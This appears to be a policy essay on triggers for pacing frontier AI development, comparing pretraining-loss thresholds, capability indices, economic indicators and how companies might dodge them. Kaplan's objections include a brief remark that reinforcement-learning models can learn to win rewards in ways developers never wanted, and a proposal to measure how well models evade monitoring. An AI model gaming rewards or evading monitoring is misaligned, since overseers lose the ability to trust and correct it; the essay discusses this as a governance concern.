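A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values of both are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, measured on internal code kept out of the training data, was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. The models could do much more after this small drop in loss.

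Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. A company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the model into an assistant or a product. It is also a continuous number, so a company can see a limit approaching, though perhaps not for long. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company whose loss was 0.04 above the limit would have had about 22 months to prepare its safeguards at the earlier rate, but would have only about three at the newer one.

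Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, but it is a little harsh on the idea, because when a company publishes its scores, as OpenAI has, others can use them to hold it accountable.

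### What perplexity can't see

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it.

His main one is that loss measures a model only after the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, and much recent progress has come from there. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

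| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company tests on its own private code, so 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic mean different things, and only the slopes of their curves are comparable. His last objection is that if companies agreed to cap pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its developers never wanted.

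These are good objections to a limit on perplexity alone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two men are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have evaluators inside the companies check them. Amodei wants some of this in law. His proposed principles for legislation include embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

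### Waiting for the economy

None of the safety rules above uses an economic effect as its trigger, but economic triggers can work well for other purposes. In the United States, unemployed people can claim extra weeks of benefits when their state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Officials already collect the figures, companies can do little to manipulate them, and the benefits help with the harm that the figures measure. A government that feared sudden job losses from AI could pass a similar law now, to take effect only if unemployment passed a set level.

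The same trigger would be useless against an engineered pandemic or a stolen model. Either could happen while employment was perfectly healthy.

### Early, late and easy to manipulate

The triggers can occur months or years apart. In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model in March 2028, using 8 × 10^25 operations. Its researchers start using the model in April, and by June their progress has doubled. The company releases the model in October. In 2031, official statistics show that AI has put many people out of work.

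| Trigger | When it applies | How the company could avoid or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Before March, once the company knows how big the run will be | Train more efficiently |
| 10^26 operations | Never | It doesn't have to do anything |
| Internal use | April | Call the use "testing" |
| Doubled progress | June, or sooner if the company expects it | Choose a flattering baseline |
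| Release | October | Postpone the launch |
| Job losses | 2031 | It can't |

Release and job losses are the easiest triggers for outsiders to check, but they come last. For capability triggers, which come earlier, regulators depend on the company for information and often for its interpretation. That dependence is a reason to put inspectors inside companies rather than wait for the launch.

Careful drafting can also make an early trigger harder to dodge. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a rule that would limit the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. They reject the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does, because companies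 should be free to spend the rest of their computing power on safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads information about what those models can do. In doubtful cases, though, they would rather count too much than too little.

False alarms matter more when a rule demands more of a company. A rough indicator, such as the size of a training run, is enough to justify a 14-day wait or an extra report to a regulator, because neither burdens the company much. Halting development for a year could cost billions and let a less careful rival take the lead, and a government that ordered a halt based on one disputed number would probably lose in court.
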